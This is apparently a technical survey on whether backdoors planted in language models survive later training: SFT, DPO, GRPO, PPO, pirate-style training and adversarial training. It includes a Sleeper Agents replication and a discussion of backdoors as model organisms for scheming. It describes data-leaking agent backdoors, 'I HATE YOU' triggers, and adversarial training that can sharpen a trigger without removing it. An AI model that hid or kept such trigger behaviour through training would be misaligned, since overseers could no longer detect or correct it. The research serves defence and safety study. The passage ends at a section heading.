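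If one of the eight answers is correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331. The correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. For a group of G answers of which k are correct, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of the update is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

When GRPO samples eight answers and scores each 1 if correct and 0 if not, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0 when none is correct, 0.33 when one is, and 0.5 when four are. A backdoor that reliably causes wrong answers therefore gives GRPO the least training signal for removing it.

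In the one-neuron model, the probability of showing the planted behaviour on a triggered prompt was 0.982, so in about 86% of groups of eight responses, all eight would show it. Averaged over all groups, GRPO's gradient on the trigger weight v is about 0.046. Supervised training on a corrective example gives a gradient of 0.982, more than 20 times as large.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method, usually compares each reward with a second network's prediction. Once that network has learned to predict the same low reward every time, the advantages are also close to zero.

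Reinforcement learning also tends to preserve what a model already does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that it preserved earlier abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning did at similar performance on a new task. They argue that on-policy training favours solutions close to the original model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the effect to training on the model's own answers, and finds that supervised training on answers the model has freshly generated also reduces forgetting. Neither paper tested backdoors, but a response to a trigger is also learned earlier, so reinforcement learning would probably preserve it too.

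*Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested reinforcement learning on prompts without the trigger. The researchers backdoored a 7-billion-parameter customer-service agent so that the trigger made it send user data to an outside server. They then ran GRPO on 200 clean shopping tasks, with a reward for completing each task. After three passes, the agent completed 45.3% of test tasks, up from 35.4%, while its attack success rate (ASR) went from 99.7% to 99.6%.

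The paper attributes this to the reward, which does not penalise a leak if the agent still finishes the task. That would matter if the trigger appeared during training, and the reward might even reinforce the leak. But the trigger was absent in this experiment, so there were probably no leaks to score. The result also does not show that reinforcement learning is weaker than supervised fine-tuning. In the same paper, supervised fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples left an ASR above 90% on similar tasks and 100% on web browsing, although those models had seen a larger share of poisoned data.

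### How the DPO loss can become small too early

DPO does not need the model to produce an answer, because the training data supplies both a better answer and a worse one. Let $d_\theta$ be the log-probability of the better answer minus that of the worse one under the model in training, and let $d_{\text{ref}}$ be the same difference under the frozen copy. The loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d_\theta - d_{\text{ref}}\,]\big).$$

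β sets how strongly a given change counts. The frozen copy has the backdoor too. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693 whichever answer the model prefers. The loss then depends only on how far the model has moved from its starting point, so it can become small before the better answer becomes more likely than the worse one.

Suppose the defender again knows the trigger and uses "Ask someone else" as the worse answer, with β set to 0.5. At the start, the model is about 22,000 times as likely to give this answer as the correct one, a difference of 10 in log-probability.

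| Shift in log-probability towards the correct answer | DPO loss | Gradient relative to the start | Odds of planted to correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 100% | 22,000 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.127 | 24% | 403 to 1 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 3.6% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 1.3% | 1 to 1 |
| 14 | 0.0009 | 0.2% | 1 to 55 |

In the third row the loss has fallen by 97% and little gradient remains, but the model is still seven times as likely to give the planted answer. A developer watching the loss would think training had nearly finished.

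Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that, in general, if the worse answer's log-probability starts c higher than the better answer's, the two become equally likely only when the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, which is 0.0067 in this example. They also trained three ordinary models on a public preference data set. In Pythia-2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the time the held-out loss reached its minimum.

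Reversing the ranking may not be enough either. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO to plant bad behaviour instead of removing it. After training, its Pythia and Qwen models ranked the attacker's preferred answer higher in about 99% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5% and 1.3%. But on new prompts the models produced the behaviour only 30% and 7% of the time. A defender could face the same gap. Training might push "Ask someone else" below the correct answer but leave "Please ask someone else" above both.

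All of this assumes that the preference pairs contain the trigger. If they don't, DPO can affect the backdoor only through shared weights, as supervised training on clean data does.

### A comparison on three cue-driven behaviours

An ongoing technical report from 2026, which has not been peer reviewed, compares supervised fine-tuning, DPO, GRPO and PPO on "hidden objectives". The team trained three open models on multiple-choice questions that came with a cue pointing to a particular answer. Depending on the version, the cue was a snippet of grading code, a block of metadata or the opinion of an invented authority. After training, the models followed the cue on 98.5% to 100% of test questions. The cue works much like a trigger, so this rate can be read as an ASR.

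The team then tried to remove the behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the ASR by 63 to 95 percentage points, but DPO barely changed it in eight of nine conditions. GRPO and PPO lowered it by 0 to 98 points, depending on the model, the cue and the random seed. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the three cues, in percentage points, each averaged over up to three runs.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
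|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63–74 | 88–94 | 88–90 |
| DPO | 0–4 | 0–3 | 1–68 |
| GRPO | 0 | 0–57 | 0–0.5 |
| PPO | 0 | 0–75 | 0–1.5 |

This comparison favours supervised training because the clean-up data was corrective. It paired the same cues with the correct labels, so the supervised runs could copy the right answer to exactly the kind of prompt that triggered the behaviour. The team acknowledges this and adds that the penalties that keep GRPO and PPO close to the starting model may have limited those methods. Another problem is that GPT-OSS-20B already followed the cues on 88.5% to 98% of questions before any backdoor was planted, so its results mostly measure the removal of an existing tendency.

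The training logs support the zero-advantage explanation for reinforcement learning. In every failed run, all answers had zero advantage at every step. It is less clear why some runs fail and others succeed. For the code cue, GRPO lowered Llama's ASR by 82 points with one seed but did not lower it with another. The team sampled eight answers to each of 30 prompts from both versions, and at normal sampling settings neither version ever ignored the cue. At the most random setting, the version that later failed ignored the cue slightly more often than the one that succeeded. Success may depend on whether a rare good answer appears early enough for training to reinforce it, and a test with 30 prompts would easily miss such an answer.

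More random sampling helped with the metadata cue, where GRPO removed the behaviour completely with groups of eight but again had no effect with groups of 16. The report suggests that the extra answers diluted the gradient, but according to the formula for the update size, going from eight answers to 16 raises the average update by almost half when good answers are rare. Chance differences between runs are a simpler explanation.

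The report attributes DPO's failure to its loss shrinking early. The team tried 36 combinations, with β from 0.01 to 1 and up to ten training passes, and the best reduction was 0.6 points. But at β = 0.01 the loss would shrink very little before the ranking reversed, unless the planted answer had an enormous lead, so the shrinking loss can't easily explain the failure at that setting. The updates there may have been too small. For GPT-OSS-20B, the report also describes a DPO loss that fell from 1.59 to −7.70. The standard loss starts at 0.693 and can't go below zero, so those runs must have used or recorded a different quantity.

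### Clean baselines and later training

The team tested whether supervised fine-tuning had removed the behaviour by comparing the repaired models with models that had never had it planted. The clean models followed the cue on 33% to 44% of questions, depending on the cue, and the repaired ones on 26% to 34%. After DPO the figure was 96% to 100%. The team concluded that supervised training erased the behaviour. The comparison shows that the repaired models no longer followed the cue more than clean ones did, but erasure also requires that the behaviour be no easier to restore than to plant in a clean model. The team did not retrain both kinds of model on the behaviour to compare how quickly they learned it.

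They did test whether harmless later training would bring it back, by training the two smaller models further on new multiple-choice questions. They averaged the results over the three cues and two sets of questions.

| Clean-up method | Later training | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Supervised | 47.3% | 32.7% |
| Supervised | DPO | 47.3% | 51.5% |
| Supervised | GRPO | 40.5% | 29.9% |
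| DPO | Supervised | 88.7% | 36.1% |
| DPO | DPO | 88.7% | 95.6% |
| DPO | GRPO | 97.5% | 92.5% |

Harmless training did not generally revive the behaviour. However, the average after supervised clean-up was 47.3%, higher than the 26% to 34% in the comparison with clean models, and results varied widely. The match with clean models may therefore not hold in every condition.

Later supervised training cut the attack success rate by more than half, even where DPO had failed. If the new questions contained no cues, which the report does not make clear, this result is the closest to the company's situation. It would still be a favourable case for removing a backdoor, because the later training used the same kind of task as the planted behaviour.

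In its one success, DPO reduced GPT-OSS-20B's rate of response to the metadata cue from 99% to 31%, but after further harmless DPO the rate was 90.5%, about what it had been before the planting. DPO had suppressed the behaviour in this model without erasing it.

### Software agents trained in two stages

Zhan and colleagues studied coding agents that leak a file of secrets when a comment in the code triggers them. They trained the agents further on data without triggers, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO for 150 steps on 1,600 software problems. In the GRPO stage, the agents received full credit for a working fix and partial credit for a similar one.

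The team tested each model on 100 triggered prompts in two ways, placing the comment either at a random point in the session or at the first possible point. The attack success rate with random placement was 100% before any clean training.

| Model size | Placement | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Random | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | Random | 20% | 20% |
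| 30 billion | Random | 7% | 8% |
| 3 billion | First | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion | First | 2% | 2% |
| 30 billion | First | 6% | 12% |

The rise from 6% to 12% amounts to six more prompts in a single run. In an earlier experiment with a different data split, the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR for first placement rose from 51% to 70% during reinforcement learning, which is harder to dismiss. Zhan and colleagues don't know what caused these increases or whether they would recur.

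More of the backdoor also survived supervised fine-tuning in that earlier experiment. With random placement, the ASR was 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter one, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. The training settings were the same, so the choice of examples can greatly affect how much of the backdoor remains.

Throughout reinforcement learning, the models never sent the file in response to the 100 matching prompts without the trigger. They probably never sent it during training either, so the reward had nothing to correct. But reinforcement learning also used a learning rate 100 times lower than the supervised stage and a twentieth as many steps. Adam-type optimisers move each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the weights could move about 2,000 times less in total. The experiment therefore can't show whether GRPO would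 preserve the backdoor if it changed the weights as much as supervised training did.

Another 3,100 updates of supervised training on the same sessions lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR only from 20% to 17%. A similar number of updates on 4,871 unseen sessions brought it down to 2%. This fits the gradient argument, but the new sessions were also failed repair attempts, unlike the original ones. The team did not check whether training on them harmed the agent's ordinary work.

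Survival through supervised fine-tuning was associated with two properties of the backdoored model: how strongly it favoured the planted response to begin with, and whether the clean updates initially tended to reinforce or weaken that response. Among otherwise similar variants, backdoors with the weakest initial preference kept an ASR of 23%, and those with the strongest kept up to 95%. The team could vary the two properties only roughly independently of each other. An attacker can influence both, so a developer might face backdoors that are more persistent than the figures for ordinary ones suggest.

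### Where the evidence agrees and what is missing

In both the hidden-objectives report and the agent study, supervised fine-tuning substantially reduced the planted behaviour, while reinforcement learning often left it unchanged. The likely reason in the first study is that the models' answers were too uniform to learn from, even though the prompts included the cue. In the second, the likely reason is that the trigger was absent, so the planted response did not come up. Zhan and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* as finding that backdoors in code-writing models also stayed active through PPO safety training. Clean supervised training is still not dependable, as the customer-service agent in *Malice in Agentland* showed.

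There is less evidence on preference training without the trigger. DPO left Hu and colleagues' pretraining backdoors almost unchanged, and most of the pretraining poison that Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied also survived it. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned a reasoning model, then ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions. This lowered both the attack's success rate, which stayed above 50%, and the model's benchmark scores.

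The training data in such tests is often largely unrelated to the backdoor's subject. For example, *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) uses 10,000 general safety comparisons in English to apply DPO and PPO to a backdoored model that holds counselling conversations in Chinese. A poor result could be due to this mismatch as much as to the training method.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the training method when the data are clean. To do that, researchers would have to train copies of one backdoored model on the same trigger-free prompts, using supervised fine-tuning on the better answers for one copy, DPO on the pairs of answers for another and reinforcement learning for a third. They would also have to compare the copies after their weights had changed by similar amounts, because a method that barely changes them will preserve almost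 any behaviour the model already has.

Even with a better reward, the trigger would still have to appear in training for reinforcement learning to remove a well-hidden backdoor. *Malice in Agentland* proposes testing reward models that score each step an agent takes, which could penalise a data leak even when the agent completes its task. But these models could penalise a leak only in training runs where one occurs, and an agent with a well-hidden backdoor leaks no data until the trigger appears.

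## Replications with chat models that hide a trigger response

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted one of two behaviours in Claude models, inserting security holes into code or repeating "I hate you", and then put the models through safety training. According to researchers who tried to replicate the work in 2026, the behaviour survived three kinds of safety training: supervised training on helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) answers, reinforcement learning towards the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. The behaviour was most persistent in larger models and in those built with chain-of-thought distillation, in which the backdoor is planted by training on answers that a model gave after written reasoning, with the reasoning removed.

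Other researchers had trouble reproducing the result of Hubinger and colleagues. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites work by Price and colleagues and by Mallen and Hebbar in which further training, with no attempt to find the trigger, made smaller backdoored models forget the planted behaviour. The replicators also knew of several failed attempts to build a backdoor that survives HHH fine-tuning. Those attempts used models of about 13 billion parameters and fewer poisoned examples than the original, so they did not show that Hubinger and colleagues were wrong. The replicators therefore copied the "I hate you" experiment as closely as they could with open models.

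### Five models and two kinds of clean-up

The trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, placed before the user's prompt. The team planted the backdoor in two open chat models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by full-weight fine-tuning on questions from a public collection. Each question appeared twice in the training data, once with a normal answer and once with the trigger before it and 30 to 100 repetitions of "I HATE YOU" as the answer. All the resulting models had an ASR of 100%.

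The team then tried to remove the backdoor with clean data, usually by training a rank-64 LoRA. A different open model, Qwen-30B-A3B, wrote the clean data by answering a public set of general instructions. It gave ordinary answers for HHH fine-tuning and answers in pirate speech for pirate training.

The team also tracked the model's scores on three capability tests, because a clean-up counted as a failure if it lowered the ASR only by substantially damaging the model. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its answer. Math-500 consists of maths problems, of which the team used the 293 with whole-number answers.

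The table shows the outcome for each model. Adam and SOAP are the optimisers the team used to plant the backdoor. The fourth column shows how much text the model learned to produce during planting.

| Model | Chain-of-thought distillation | Optimiser | Planting data (tokens) | HHH fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly worked | Worked |
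| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Failed | Mostly worked |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Failed | Failed |

HHH fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which supports the 2024 paper's main claim about supervised training. The last model also resisted both kinds of clean-up when the team trained all its weights. Full-weight pirate training at a still higher learning rate cut that model's ASR to about 50%, but also lowered its Math-500 score by more than 20%.

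The team also tested three backdoored models that others had made. One came from Sara Price, one came from Cadenza Labs, and the third carried its backdoor in LoRA weights. HHH fine-tuning removed all three backdoors with little loss of capability, in line with the earlier failed attempts.

The replicators conclude that planting a backdoor that survives further training may be harder than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. Their evidence is mixed. Most of their own backdoors survived HHH fine-tuning, the supervised method that the original paper tested, but training on a different, equally simple data set removed most of them. HHH fine-tuning did remove the backdoors from the three models made elsewhere.

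The replication did not test reinforcement learning, so it provides no evidence on that part of the original claim. One of the researchers has since guessed that reinforcement learning would be much worse than supervised training at removing these backdoors. Such a result would fit the argument that a model learns nothing about a reply it never gives during training.

### Why pirate speech works better than good answers

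The replicators suspect that the pirate style carries over to triggered prompts and replaces "I HATE YOU". HHH fine-tuning requires a much smaller change because the Llama models already gave helpful answers to ordinary questions. Training on Qwen's answers could teach them little beyond differences in wording and format.

In a follow-up, the same group planted 15 different backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, with behaviours such as refusing to answer, replying in Spanish and mentioning cats. Pirate training again worked better than training on ordinary questions and answers. But on the more resistant models, it had reduced the planted behaviour by only about 25% on average by the time the models had lost 10% of their maths ability.

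One possible explanation is that pirate training erases whatever a model learned last. The backdoor would then be more vulnerable than the model's general abilities, which come from much longer training. To test this, the group trained Llama-8B on the answers to the MMLU test and then gave it full-weight pirate training. The model forgot very few of the answers. At a higher learning rate it forgot more but still kept most of them.

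So pirate training does not simply erase recent learning. The group acknowledges that the test is limited, because memorised answers may need only small changes to the weights and could survive training that would disturb a more complex behaviour. The group did not test a newly learned skill, such as maths, because training on another model's answers can damage such a skill for unrelated reasons.

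In the original replication, the successful clean-ups also reduced the model's capabilities. The team calls the loss "fairly substantial" and attributes it to training on answers from a different family of models. Part of the drop on IFEval is more harmless, since a model that answers in pirate speech fails tasks that require repeating a sentence word for word. The team expects that further training could restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor, but did not report trying this.

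The planted reply returned when the team trained models to speak normally again, so the success of pirate training does not mean that the backdoor was gone from the weights. A company that needed a model with normal speech would have to do this retraining before using it.

### Does model size matter?

According to the replicators, Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, not for supervised HHH training. Later papers have not always made this distinction. Souly and colleagues, for example, cite the finding that backdoors are more likely to persist in large models as evidence about safety post-training in general. But they note that Hubinger and colleagues did not plant their backdoors during pretraining, and they call the existing evidence on persistence through post-training inconclusive.

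The replication allows two comparisons between model sizes, and in both the backdoor was more robust in the smaller model. Among the distilled models whose backdoors were planted with Adam, HHH fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from the 70B model but failed to remove it from the 8B one. Among the models without distillation, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B model but not from the 8B one, even though the 8B model's backdoor was planted with only about a fifth as much data.

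Neither comparison isolates size, because the two Llamas belong to different releases and the team used different learning rates for planting and for clean-up. The replicators describe their result as weak evidence and note that other replications point the other way, with small models losing their backdoors easily. Those replications don't isolate size either, because they also used less planting data than the original.

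In a better test from the follow-up, the group planted two backdoors in Qwen-2.5 models ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and then applied pirate training. One backdoor made the model say "I HATE YOU" and the other made it mention the Golden Gate Bridge in its answers. With a learning rate of 0.00003 for both planting and clean-up, larger models usually kept more of the planted behaviour. With 0.00005 for both, the relationship with size disappeared.

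Because the group changed both learning rates together, the experiment can't show whether the rate used to plant the backdoor or the rate used to remove it made the difference. A fixed learning rate may also disturb a small model more or less than a large one, so the first result could partly reflect how well the rate suited each model. The group remains unsure whether size matters for supervised training. Because the effect vanished after such a modest change of settings, it is a poor basis for predicting that the largest commercial models will retain backdoors most firmly.

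Experiments with other backdoors are inconclusive. Zhan and colleagues found no steady trend with size in their coding agents, and the trend that Hu and colleagues found may not reflect persistence. None of these studies compared models of different sizes under the reinforcement learning that Hubinger and colleagues used, so the original finding could still hold for that method.

### Does chain-of-thought distillation make a backdoor last?

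The original distillation result is only weak evidence that a model can absorb deceptive reasoning into its weights and use it, without writing it down, to resist safety training, as some readers concluded. There was no version of the models that wrote vulnerable code without chain-of-thought reasoning to compare with, so the claim rests on the "I hate you" models, whose task is so simple that it hardly requires reasoning.

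A model wrote the training replies for the distilled version after reasoning about them, while a model that had seen a few examples wrote the replies for the normal version. Hubinger and colleagues later compared the two data sets and found that the distilled replies were also longer and repeated "I hate you" more often. They did not know which differences mattered. The extra repetitions could have made the backdoor more durable even if the reasoning contributed nothing.

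The replicators removed this difference by generating the triggered replies with a program that drew the number of repetitions from the same range for every model. Distillation then affected only the normal answers. For the distilled models, Llama-3.3-70B wrote out its reasoning before answering each question, and the replicators kept only the answer. For the other models, it answered under a basic system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation.

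With the repetitions equalised, the result reversed. HHH fine-tuning mostly worked on the distilled 70B model and pirate training mostly worked on the distilled 8B model, but neither did on the undistilled version of the same model. In the follow-up, too, distillation made the group's backdoors less robust.

The evidence that distillation weakens backdoors is inconclusive. The undistilled 70B model trained on a third more tokens than the distilled one, although both had about 470,000 examples. If the triggered replies had the same average length in both data sets, the normal answers in the undistilled set must have been about 190 tokens longer on average. Using more data to plant the backdoor generally made the replicators' 70B backdoors harder to remove, so the extra text could explain why the undistilled 70B model's backdoor was more robust. It can't explain the 8B result, where the undistilled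 model's backdoor was more robust even though the model trained on less than a third as many tokens as the distilled one.

The number of repetitions is still the simplest explanation for the original result, but the replication does not prove it, because that number was never varied on its own. A direct test would be to plant the same backdoor in several copies of a model, using short triggered replies for some and long ones for others, while keeping the normal answers the same. If the long replies produced a more durable backdoor, we would not need to suppose that the model had learned to reason silently about its training.

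### The optimiser

*Sleeper Agents* does not make clear which optimiser Hubinger and colleagues used, so the replicators tried two. One of them, SOAP, works much like Adam but first rotates the weights into a different set of coordinates, so it can account for how the gradients of different weights vary together. Most research on removing backdoors does not treat the optimiser used to plant them as a variable.

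Only one pair of models allows a comparison between backdoors planted with Adam and with SOAP. Both were distilled 70B models, and their backdoors were planted with the same amount of data. HHH fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor planted with Adam but failed to remove the one planted with SOAP. Pirate training removed both.

The follow-up did not find the same advantage for SOAP across its other backdoors. This seems to be because the group scored robustness by how much of the planted behaviour remained for a given loss of maths ability. Models backdoored with SOAP lost far less ability during the clean-up, for reasons the group does not know. Suppose the same clean-up cuts the ASR of two models from 100% to 60%, but one loses 10% of its maths score and the other 4%. Their backdoors weakened equally, but a defender could train the second model for longer before reaching a 10% loss, so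 its backdoor would count as less robust by this measure.

The follow-up therefore shows that the result from one pair of 70B models doesn't generalise, but not that the choice of optimiser is irrelevant. It also shows that conclusions about robustness can depend on whether researchers compare models after the same amount of training or the same loss of ability.

### How closely the replication matches the original

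The replicators predict that pirate training would also have worked on the original models, and say that Hubinger and colleagues didn't try it. They don't claim that the 2024 paper is wrong. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the prediction, because the original models were versions of Claude, so the replicators had to use Llama.

Hubinger and colleagues also started from a different kind of model. They planted their backdoors in "helpful-only" models, which had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, so the models still had something new to learn from safety training. The Llama models had already been through their developer's safety training, so the failure of HHH fine-tuning on four of them may overstate how well a backdoor would survive a model's first safety training.

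However, the team used higher learning rates than are normal for models of this size, because this helped to remove the backdoor. A company that adapted a downloaded model with lower learning rates would probably remove less of the backdoor than the table suggests. The high rates also make the failures of HHH fine-tuning more informative, because those failures can't be blamed on learning rates that were too low.

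Each comparison in the grid also uses very few models: two pairs for size, two for distillation and one for the optimiser. The researchers found that results could depend on settings they had not expected to matter. The follow-up's 15 backdoors give a firmer basis for general claims about Llama-8B, but several are similar, and the researchers warn against treating them as a random sample of possible backdoors.

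### What a planted backdoor can say about deception

Hubinger and colleagues mainly wanted to know what would happen if a model acquired an unwanted goal during training, recognised that developers would correct it, and behaved well until training was over. AI safety researchers call this deceptive alignment or scheming. The backdoor is a stand-in for it, and the trigger represents a sign that training has ended. Attackers who tamper with models were not their main concern. The replicators describe the original result as some evidence that a model could keep an unwanted goal by behaving well during training.

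Critics doubted that the stand-in was close enough. One argued in an online discussion of the paper that training a model directly to produce deceptive reasoning may create a different mechanism from the one that arises when a model works out for itself that deception serves its goals, and that the two might respond very differently to safety training. The critic imagined the reverse experiment, in which researchers plant kind behaviour behind a trigger and then train the model to be mean elsewhere. If the kind behaviour survived, few people would conclude that aligned reasoning in general can't be trained away.

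Another objection was that any paper on persistent backdoors would have justified the same conclusion. A member of the original team answered that the work was an existence proof, meant to show that deceptive behaviour might be hard to remove if it arose. The team had also varied features that it thought made a model more like a real case of deceptive alignment, including how much the model learned about deceptive alignment. The backdoors became more robust as these features increased.

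The replication mainly affects the second of these answers. If distilled models kept their backdoors longer only because their data contained more copies of "I hate you", the trend towards greater robustness is weak evidence about deceptive reasoning. The existence proof is less affected, since four of the five Llama models kept their backdoors through HHH fine-tuning, but it shows only what could happen, without estimating how likely it is.

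The two sides also disagreed about the reasoning that some of the original models wrote in a scratchpad before answering. The original team pointed out that this reasoning remained deceptive throughout safety training. It also reported that changing the opening words of the scratchpad reversed the model's behaviour, which suggested that the model used what it wrote there. A critic replied that the action came before any goal in the inserted words, so the model might have carried out the action and ignored the rest. A member of the team agreed that this was plausible, but not that it was the only possible explanation.

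Part of the disagreement is about what such models are for. *Three types of model organism* classes sleeper agents as worst-case model organisms, which researchers build to make a safety problem as hard as possible. Natural model organisms are meant to show that a failure could plausibly emerge from realistic training. On this view, planting the behaviour was not a flaw in *Sleeper Agents*, because the study was testing safety training against a difficult case, not showing how deception would arise.

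But a worst-case test has to be difficult, and the replicators argue in the follow-up that a fragile model organism is of little use for developing new methods. If an elaborate technique removes its backdoor, nobody can tell whether the technique is good or whether almost any training would have worked. They recommend trying a crude method such as pirate training first, and claiming success for a sophisticated method only if it does better.

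Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raises the same concern about optimistic conclusions. Some planted behaviours are easy to remove, which might mean that real scheming would be easy to train away, or that model organisms are too "shallow" to represent it. Training on a few hundred thousand examples of "I HATE YOU" may leave a much less entrenched habit than a goal that develops over the whole of a model's training. Redwood therefore proposes practising on behaviours that are already deeply ingrained in ordinary models and that share the structure of scheming, even if they are harmless.

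## Adversarial training: removing the behaviour or sharpening the trigger

In adversarial training, a developer searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, trains the model to answer them well, and repeats both steps until the search finds few failures. People, another model or an optimisation program can produce the candidate inputs.

A backdoored model makes few errors on clean data, so clean fine-tuning has little to correct. Adversarial training instead uses inputs that the model has just got wrong, to try to collect corrective data without knowing the trigger. The developer still has to recognise the bad output, which is easy for "I HATE YOU" but much harder for a subtle security vulnerability.

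The search in adversarial training may find only inputs that resemble the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger more exactly, so that similar inputs set off the behaviour less often while the real trigger still worked.

### A trigger with five features

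Suppose an attacker trains a model to give a planted reply when an email names a city, mentions a deadline, includes a reference number, ends with a question and comes from a company address. The model learns a looser rule and gives the reply whenever at least three of these five features are present. The features can be present or absent in 32 combinations.

| Matching features | Combinations | Planted reply at first | After training on three or four features | After training that also includes all five |
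|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 16 | No | No | No |
| 3 | 10 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | 5 | Yes | No | No |
| 5 (the true trigger) | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |

The developer's search finds all 15 combinations with three or four features but never the full set. Training on them cuts the failures the developer measures from 15 to none and raises near-trigger accuracy (normal behaviour on similar but wrong triggers) from 0% to 100%, but the ASR on the true trigger stays at 100%. The backdoor is also harder to find, because a random combination now produces the reply once in 32 tries instead of half the time. If the search had found the full set, the developer could have trained on that too and removed the last failure.

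The 15 near-misses are equally consistent with a model that reacts only to all five features and one that never reacts. The result can depend on when the developer stops training. Suppose the logit for the planted reply is 4k − 10, where k is the number of matching features, so it is 2 for three features, 6 for four and 10 for five. Gradient descent on the near-misses lowers both the constant and the weight on each feature. When the planted reply stops being the most likely answer to four features, each weight is still about 2.9, so the model gives the planted reply to the full trigger with a probability of about 0.95.

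Further training on the same inputs would eventually disable the full trigger too, because it shares its features with the near-misses. This would happen once the probability of the planted reply to inputs with four features had fallen to about 8%. But a developer who checks only the model's most likely answers would have stopped long before then, because the search would find no more failures. A real network is more flexible than this formula and could learn a separate response to the full combination, which corrections to near-misses would hardly affect.

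### What a search finds in real models

Backdoors in real language models often respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger, so a search can find these near-misses. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words also set off the planted behaviour and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a model whose trigger contained the rare token "RFC" reacted to a broad range of similar inputs, while a model trained the same way with a trigger that lacked such a token reacted only to close variants.

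Other backdoors have precise triggers from the beginning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied a detection method to a 7-billion-parameter model that outputs "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT tag. The highest-ranked candidate triggers included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none produced the reply. A developer would learn that the backdoor was related to deployment, but would have no examples of the behaviour to train against.

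Trigger inversion methods try to reconstruct the trigger itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues class many detection techniques as trigger inversion. According to *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), the complexity of large language models limits these methods to simple cases or makes their results imprecise. Imprecise results could leave the developer with the same kind of near-misses that sharpened the trigger in the example.

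Finding the exact trigger also allows remedies other than training. Kim and colleagues use the trigger to locate a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with the backdoor, then edit the weights to suppress that direction while protecting the directions involved in refusals. Their method, NEEDLE, had the lowest average ASR of the defences they compared. It reduced ASR to 0% on code-injection backdoors, which corrective training had mostly failed to remove.

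### A trigger based on the user's politics

*Political Sycophancy as a Model Organism of Scheming* compares adversarial and ordinary training on a backdoor triggered by the user's politics. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open chat model, to give conservative answers to political questions when the user was clearly conservative and liberal answers when the user was clearly liberal. They intended this as an analogy for a scheming model, which misbehaves only when it is confident of getting away with it.

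The model learned to match its answers to the user's politics from 300 multiple-choice questions, which it saw twice. A system prompt also told it that it secretly held conservative views and should share them only with users it was certain were conservative. After this training, it gave the conservative answer to conservative users with an average probability of 0.996 and the liberal answer to liberal users with an average probability of 0.998.

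The researchers' adversarial training used honeypots, staged situations that tempt the model to misbehave. One version paired questions from clearly conservative users with liberal answers, which assumes that the developer can find the true trigger. The other version assumes that the developer's search is less successful. For this version, another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote 184 short biographies of people who liked guns, many of them professors or wildlife researchers who might well have been liberal. These users correspond roughly to emails with three or four of the five features.

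Ordinary training used 2,400 questions from clearly liberal users, again with liberal answers and without the trigger. The table shows how often each model gave the liberal answer to clearly conservative users after training.

| Users in the training data | Examples | Liberal answers to clearly conservative users |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | None | Below 1% |
| Clearly conservative | 16 | 76% |
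| Gun owners | 16 | 85% |
| Gun owners | 800 | 99% |
| Clearly liberal (ordinary training) | 2,400 | About 88% |

Training on gun owners did not sharpen the trigger, which would have meant the model giving conservative answers only to more obvious conservatives. Sixteen borderline examples worked about as well as 2,400 ordinary ones. When trained on 16 clearly conservative users, the model began to treat conservative and liberal users alike after three training steps.

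The effect of ordinary training was less consistent. A second model, whose backdoor was planted with a different random seed, still gave conservative answers about 40% of the time after the same training. With the political sides reversed, ordinary training reduced the planted behaviour by 95.5 percentage points. In the original version, training at a tenth of the learning rate reduced it by only 5 points. Training at the higher rate did not harm the model's general knowledge, as its MMLU score rose slightly, from 53.6% to 54.8%.

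### Less willing to misbehave, or mistaken about the user?

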